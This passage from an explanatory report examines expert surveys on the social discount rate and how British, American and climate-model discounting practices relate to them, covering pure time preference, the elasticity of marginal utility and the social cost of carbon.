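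This calculation is rough because only economists who favoured adjusting for risk were asked the climate question, and they may disagree about climate for ethical reasons unrelated to risk. A few extreme answers, such as the 27% that Weitzman received, can also inflate a standard deviation. Still, growing agreement and the narrower question both seem to have reduced the spread of answers, and the 2014 figures on their own overstate how far economists had converged.

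### Economists as judges of ethics

Freeman and Groom point out that the true social discount rate cannot be observed even in hindsight, so nobody can build a track record of estimating it correctly. Economists' training also doesn't obviously help with the ethical part of the choice. Nesje and colleagues, the four researchers who ran the 2014 survey, accept that economists have no special expertise on ethical questions, and put the same survey questions to philosophers.

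They searched philosophy databases for work on discounting, asked well-known academics for more names, and listed 46 philosophers. Between October 2016 and April 2017, 29 of them replied, a response rate of 63%, which is about twice the economists'. A new search in 2019 produced ten more names, but none of them took part. Only 15 philosophers gave any numbers, and each numerical question got between 10 and 14 answers.

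The philosophers' mean recommended rate was 2.27%, the same as the economists', and their median was 2.4%. All but one of the philosophers would accept 2%. Their median δ was zero, lower than the economists', but their median η was higher (about 1.25, against 1 for the economists). With positive growth, a higher η raises the discount rate and so offsets the lower δ. The philosophers also gave ethical issues an average weight of 78.5%, compared with 61.5% among economists.

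The philosophers' and economists' mean recommended rates are identical partly by luck. Only 11 philosophers recommended a rate, and if their opinions vary as much as the economists' do, chance could move their mean by about one percentage point in either direction. Nesje and colleagues' test found no difference between the groups, but with so few philosophers it would probably have detected only a large one. The evidence that philosophers favour a lower δ and put more weight on ethics is somewhat better. Both differences are significant at the 5% level and in the direction the researchers expected, but two such results out of six comparisons are not overwhelming evidence.

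Nesje and colleagues also found that half of the philosophers recommended exactly the interest rate they had forecast, compared with 27% of the economists. This is strange because the philosophers put so much weight on ethics. Some of them may have fallen back on a familiar number.

Almost half of the philosophers who replied gave no numbers. All but one of the 29 wrote comments, which suggest why. One thought it impossible to split 100% between ethics and facts, because the question of justice can be answered only after the facts are known. Another denied that one rate could serve for natural assets, financial investments and infrastructure. A third wanted to replace discount rates with an index of sustainability. A fourth proposed an η of zero for wrongful harm to future generations, such as climate change, and 1.5 for everything else, but the form had only one box for η.

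Many of these comments reflected discomfort with adding up discounted wellbeing, which leaves no obvious place for rights and duties. Respondents from both professions mentioned an alternative that weights generations by how well off they are compared with others, rather than by when they live, so that the poorest generation counts most. People who reject the usual framework are mostly missing from the philosophers' averages, so the 2.27% shows agreement between economists and those philosophers who were willing to work within it.

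The best reply to the objection is that expert answers can serve as evidence and argument without having political authority. Freeman and Groom use them this way, and quote the economist Partha Dasgupta's remark that social ethics contains "an irremediably democratic element". The alternatives also have problems. If a government relies on one eminent person's judgement, as with the Stern Review, the rate depends on whom it appoints. It could instead ask the public, but the results depend heavily on how researchers frame the choice. Studies in which people choose between public benefits for different generations often find rates close to 1% or lower, but in 2026 Disque and colleagues found a pure time preference of around 4%.

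### Have opinions changed since 2014?

There is little sign that expert opinion had changed by 2021. In the survey by Gollier and colleagues, the median rate for a sure benefit was 2%, and the economists who wanted a single rate for all projects recommended 2.26% on average for benefits 100 years away. Europeans again favoured lower rates than others, by about half a percentage point for a sure benefit.

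The newest answers come from Freeman and Groom's survey, which opened in January 2026. Anyone with the link could respond. Freeman and Groom shared it through social media, learned societies and 70 e-mails to British university departments. They also sent it to academics they had invited to advise them, and the Treasury passed it on to public bodies. Of the 404 people who followed the link, 112 answered at least one question and 69 answered at least 20. About two-thirds lived in Britain or were British citizens, and 81% had their highest qualification in economics.

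| Median answer | 2014 survey | 2026, everyone | 2026, invited academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Elasticity of marginal utility (η) | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Growth over 100 years (g) | 1.6% | 1% | 1% |
| Number who answered on δ | 180 | 68 | 9 |

For a risk-free project with effects in 100 years, the median recommendation was 1.5%, half a percentage point lower than in 2014. Lower growth forecasts could account for the whole drop, so it is weak evidence that economists now care more about future generations. With δ at 0.5% and η at 1, the simple Ramsey Rule gives 2.1% when growth is 1.6%, and 1.5% when growth is 1%. The new forecasts were also for Britain alone, while those in 2014 were for the world. One respondent calculated that British household consumption per person had grown by less than 0.5% a year over two decades.

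These respondents also wanted an allowance for risk. Their median rate for a medium-risk project with effects in 100 years was 2.4%, and 55% thought the risk premium should vary between projects. Among the invited academics, 11 of 12 thought so, but only 3 of the 12 government respondents did.

This survey has serious limits as a repeat of the 2014 survey. It used an open link with no list of invitees, so those who answered can't be compared with those who didn't. The respondents had also just read the official values, and their medians for δ and η match these exactly. They rejected the official growth figure of 2%, so they weren't simply copying, but it is easier to disagree with a growth forecast than with a number for δ.

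The invited academics' median δ of 0.1% is based on only nine people and may not hold for leading specialists generally. In 2014, the 11 respondents from the American advisory panel had a median of 0.5%.

The new answers are also not independent of the old ones. One respondent defended the official δ of 0.5% because it was the median in the 2014 survey. The invited academics included Drupp and Nesje, and because the survey was anonymous, nobody can tell whether their answers are among the nine.

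## How have governments and climate economists used the survey?

Climate economists have used the survey's answers directly as inputs to their models. Governments have relied on it much less. Britain chose a pure rate of time preference (δ) of 0.5% eleven years before the survey found the same median, and the United States based its 2% discount rate on bond yields in 2023.

### Britain

The British Treasury publishes its rules for judging public projects in a manual called the Green Book. Since 2003 the standard discount rate has been 3.5%:

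0.5% + 1 × 2% + 1% = 3.5%

The 0.5% is pure time preference (δ), the 1 is η, and the 2% is expected growth in consumption per person. The final 1%, which the Treasury calls L, covers catastrophic risk. It combines the chance that society collapses, the chance that a project becomes obsolete, and a small allowance for benefits that rise and fall with the economy.

The 0.5% predates the 2014 survey. A 1995 paper by David Pearce and David Ulph, part of the background to the 2003 rules, used 0.3% as its central value for δ and 0.5% as its upper value. In 2008 the Treasury added a second calculation for very long-term projects, with δ at zero, to bring its guidance into line with the Stern Review. British guidance therefore already contained both the survey's median answer (0.5%) and its most common one (zero).

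The Treasury had its discount rate reviewed in the 2010s. Freeman, Groom and Spackman (2018), in *Social Discount Rates for Cost-Benefit Analysis*, tried other defensible values in the formula and got results from 1% to 4.5%. They called 3.5% a good consensus position, and the Treasury kept it. They cited the survey as one piece of evidence among several. It supports the official figures less than the match between its median δ and the Treasury's δ, both 0.5%, suggests. They thought respondents had typically included catastrophic risk in their answers on δ, so those answers should be compared with the Treasury's δ and L combined, 1.5% in total. The survey's mean (1.1%) and median (0.5%) are both lower than that.

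When the simple Ramsey Rule is applied to respondents' own answers, the mean rate is 3.48%, very close to the Treasury's 3.5%. Freeman and colleagues reported this figure beside the lower mean recommendation and pointed out that the survey was about projects lasting a century, whereas most British projects are shorter. The 3.48% is still a poor match because it contains no separate addition for risk, while the Treasury's rate includes one, L, and would be 2.5% without it.

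The survey had a clearer role in the next review, which the Treasury commissioned from Freeman and Groom in December 2025 and received in June 2026.

| Component | Current Green Book | 2026 recommendation | Median in the 2014 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Elasticity of marginal utility (η) | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Growth (g) | 2% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Adjustment for rare disasters | none | −0.5% | not asked |
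| Rate before adding risk | 2.5% | 1.875% from the formula, 2% chosen | 2% recommended |
| Addition for risk | 1% | 1% | left out |
| Rate for the first 30 years | 3.5% | 3% | not asked |

Freeman and Groom argue for keeping δ at 0.5%, citing first the 2014 median, then the median of their own new survey and the value already in use. They also weigh the ethical arguments. With δ at zero, and no growth or risk, a planner would be indifferent between a hospital today and the same hospital in 1,000 years, which seems absurd for a public investment. With δ at 0.5%, one hospital today is worth about as much as two in 140 years. They don't think this example is decisive, and they accept that the most direct ethical argument favours zero. The 2014 median helped them choose a small positive number, because they could not derive one from theory.

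They exclude extinction risk from δ, so the survey's median supports their choice only if respondents excluded it too. But in 2018 they had described the survey's answers as typically including catastrophic risk. Freeman and Groom also co-wrote the survey, so their reliance on it is not an independent endorsement.

They put more weight on British evidence than on the survey when choosing η. The survey's median of 1 would have justified keeping the Treasury's existing value, but the British evidence mostly points to values between 1 and 1.5. The Treasury already uses a similar number, 1.3, to give more weight to benefits for poorer people, and they wanted a single figure for both purposes. With η at 1, their formula would have given a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 1.875%.

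Freeman and Groom checked the 1.875% estimate against other sources. Inflation-protected British government bonds were yielding between 1.7% and 2.2% in June 2026, depending on their maturity. Expert surveys and foreign guidelines also pointed to about 2%, so Freeman and Groom settled on that. Estimates of how much to add for risk on the average project varied more, from 0.5% in their theoretical model to 1.9% based on financial markets. They chose about 1%, which respondents to their own survey favoured.

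This 2% equals the 2014 survey's median recommendation, but the survey asked about effects more than 100 years away, while the review's 2% applies only to the first 30 years. The review's risk-free rate then drops to 1.5% for years 31 to 75 and 1.25% for years 76 to 125. Over a full century this averages about 1.6% a year, so for the long horizon the survey asked about, the review's rate is lower than the median economist recommended in 2014. At the review's rates, a sure benefit of $1 million due in 100 years would be worth about $207,000 today, compared with $138,000 at a constant 2%.

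The same benefit from an ordinary project, with the 1% for risk added to the discount rate, would be worth about $78,000. Freeman and Groom would use a lower starting rate, 1.5%, for projects whose benefits come mainly in disasters, such as pandemic preparations. Beyond 125 years they would stop using a standard discount rate and have officials analyse the effects on wellbeing directly.

They would also abolish the second calculation, which sets δ at zero, the most common answer in the 2014 survey. They want one official rate for each level of risk and length of time. Appraisals of long-term projects would instead list undiscounted costs and benefits by date, so that people could discuss fairness between generations separately.

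The Treasury does not have to follow the recommendations, because the review's terms of reference leave ministers free to reject them. The official rate was still 3.5% when Freeman and Groom reported.

### The United States

The American counterpart of the Green Book is Circular A-4, in which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies how to compare the costs and benefits of regulations. The 2003 version sets a discount rate of 3% for regulations that reduce consumption, based on the average real yield on ten-year government bonds over the previous 30 years. For regulations that displace private investment, it sets a rate of 7%, based on the pre-tax return on capital.

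In April 2023 OMB published a draft that dropped the 7% rate and repeated the bond calculation with newer data, which gave 1.7%. The final version, published in November, used a rate of 2%. Freeman and Groom attribute the extra 0.3 percentage points to a technical adjustment for inflation. Inflation-protected bonds compensate investors for rises in the consumer price index, but OMB wanted a real return measured against the personal consumption price index, which tends to rise more slowly and so gives the same bond a higher real return.

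OMB's 2% discount rate matches the survey's median, but OMB did not use the survey to reach it. Officials could at most take the survey as reassurance that most specialists would find the rate acceptable.

Several outside reviewers had already told OMB to choose 2%, in *Individual Peer Reviewer Comments on Proposed OMB Circular No. A-4, "Regulatory Analysis"* (Aldy, Blomquist and colleagues, 2023). Kenneth Gillingham of Yale supported the use of bond yields but thought that 1.7% conveyed "false precision", and Kip Viscusi said it was more finely tuned than the evidence warranted. William Pizer added that 30-year bonds gave slightly more than 2%, and that using too low a rate does more damage over long periods. If the right rate is 2%, using 1.7% overvalues a dollar due in 10 years by about 2.5 cents and one due in 30 years by about 5 cents. All three reviewers argued mainly from markets and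 practicality, not from what other economists recommended.

Pizer and Christina Romer objected more sharply to the draft's treatment of risk. It told agencies to convert uncertain benefits into certainty-equivalents and then discount them at the risk-free rate, which is also how the 2014 survey framed its question. Both thought the conversion too hard for most agencies. Romer pointed out that companies rarely attempt it and instead compare the expected return with a higher, risk-adjusted rate. She tentatively suggested adding between half a point and two points to the risk-free rate, with less for regulations that work like insurance, possibly including those on climate. Pizer proposed adding about one point, for a standard rate of 3%. A companion circular on federal spending did allow an average addition of 1.1 points, for a rate of 3.1%, close to what Freeman and Groom later recommended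 for Britain.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also used 2% as its central near-term rate when it revised the social cost of carbon in 2023, with 1.5% and 2.5% as alternatives. It estimated the damage from a tonne emitted in 2020 at about $190 at the central rate, $340 at 1.5% and $120 at 2.5%. The method combined the two approaches to discounting. The EPA applied the Ramsey formula to many possible paths of economic growth, so damage counted for less in futures where people were richer, but it chose δ and η to match bond yields instead of taking them from the economists surveyed in 2014.

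In January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the 2023 circular, and in February OMB restored the 2003 version, with its rates of 3% and 7%. A separate order disbanded the interagency group on the social cost of carbon and withdrew its guidance. Freeman and Groom interpret this as removing the EPA's rates as well. The 3% and 7% rates were still in force when they reported in June 2026. A benefit of $1 million due in 100 years is worth about $52,000 today at 3% and about $1,150 at 7%. The 3% rate is an average of bond yields from roughly 1973 to 2003, so it leaves out the past two decades.

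Susan Dudley, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, had warned of such a reversal. In her comment on the draft, reprinted in Dudley (2025), *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*, she wrote that parts of it seemed "designed to steer analytical results to support this administration's policy preferences". She expected the next administration to respond with its own revisions, and wanted agencies to show results for a range of reasonable rates. Viscusi had similarly asked OMB to keep 3% as a second rate.

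Other countries' rules may match the survey's results without being based on them. Sweden's 2026 guidance sets δ at 0.5% and η at 1, which are the survey's medians but also the values Britain has used since 2003. Ireland sets δ at 1%, and New Zealand allows any value from 0% to 2%.

### Climate models

The survey has had its most direct effect in DICE, a model of the world economy and climate that William Nordhaus developed. In DICE, economic activity produces emissions, emissions raise the temperature, and warming reduces output. A computer then searches for the path of emission cuts that gives the highest total of discounted wellbeing. On that path, society cuts emissions until avoiding one more tonne would cost as much as the damage it prevents, which is the social cost of carbon:

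social cost of carbon = sum over all future years of Dₜ × e^(−δt) × (Cₜ / C₀)^(−η)

Dₜ is the damage in year t from one extra tonne emitted now, and Cₜ / C₀ is consumption per person in that year relative to today. Someone using the model has to choose δ and η. The model itself produces consumption growth, so the calculation doesn't use the survey's growth forecasts or recommended discount rates.

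Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues (2020), a team that included all four of the survey's authors, ran DICE with the δ and η that each economist had given in 2014. They reported the results in *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*. In Nordhaus's version of the model, warming reached about 3.5°C by 2100 on the optimal path. In the new runs, about three-quarters of the economists' pairs of values produced an optimal path consistent with the UN's 2°C target, and about a third produced one consistent with 1.5°C.

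The economists' values only partly explain the change. Hänsel and colleagues had also updated the model's account of how carbon and heat move through the climate, raised its estimates of damage, and allowed large-scale removal of carbon from the air to start much sooner. The three-quarters figure reflects only what the economists' values imply in this particular model, since nobody asked them whether they endorsed the 2°C target.

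To get a single social cost of carbon, one can run the model once with the median δ (0.5%) and the median η (1), or run it separately for each economist and take the median of the results. The second method gives a much lower figure, for the same reason that combining the survey's medians in the Ramsey formula was misleading. At the 2.1% discount rate that the median pair gives, a dollar of damage in 100 years counts for about 12 cents today. At 3%, the median of the economists' individual Ramsey rates, it counts for 5 cents.

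Taking the median of the separate runs seems more faithful to the economists because it keeps each person's δ and η together. But it also assumes that they accept the simple Ramsey Rule, and most of them recommended a lower rate than the rule gives. The median pair may not match any respondent's answers, but its rate of 2.1% is close, partly by luck, to the 2% that the median economist recommended. The median pair is therefore probably the better choice for someone who wants a carbon price consistent with the economists' advice on discounting.

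Nesje and colleagues (2023) compared the economists' median pair with the philosophers', which was a δ of 0.075% and an η of 1.25. The two pairs gave social costs of carbon of $227 and $219 a tonne, and on the best path both gave warming of about 1.4°C in 2100. The results were similar because the effects of the philosophers' lower δ and higher η almost cancelled out.

How well they cancel depends on growth. Under the simple rule, the economists' pair gives a rate of 0.5% + g and the philosophers' pair gives 0.075% + 1.25g. These rates are equal when growth is 1.7%, which is also the economists' mean forecast. If growth stopped, the economists' rate would be 0.5% and the philosophers' 0.075%, so the philosophers would want considerably more done for the distant future. Their agreement on climate policy is therefore weakest in futures where warming does the most harm to the economy.

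Many modellers still take δ and η from markets instead. In the 2023 version of DICE, Lint Barrage and Nordhaus set δ at 1% and η at 1.5, partly so that the model's return on climate investment would fit observed returns on assets. Freeman and Groom also describe a 2025 study by Johannes Emmerling and colleagues that sets δ at 1.546% so that its model reproduces a risk-free interest rate of 1%. A δ found this way depends on the modeller's assumptions about growth, risk and η, so an error in any of those makes δ wrong too. The survey avoids this problem by asking economists for δ directly, but their answers don't have to fit any observed interest rate.

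Richard Tol and co-authors have used the data differently, to help calibrate preferences across countries. This goes beyond what the survey was designed for, because respondents were asked only for single global values.
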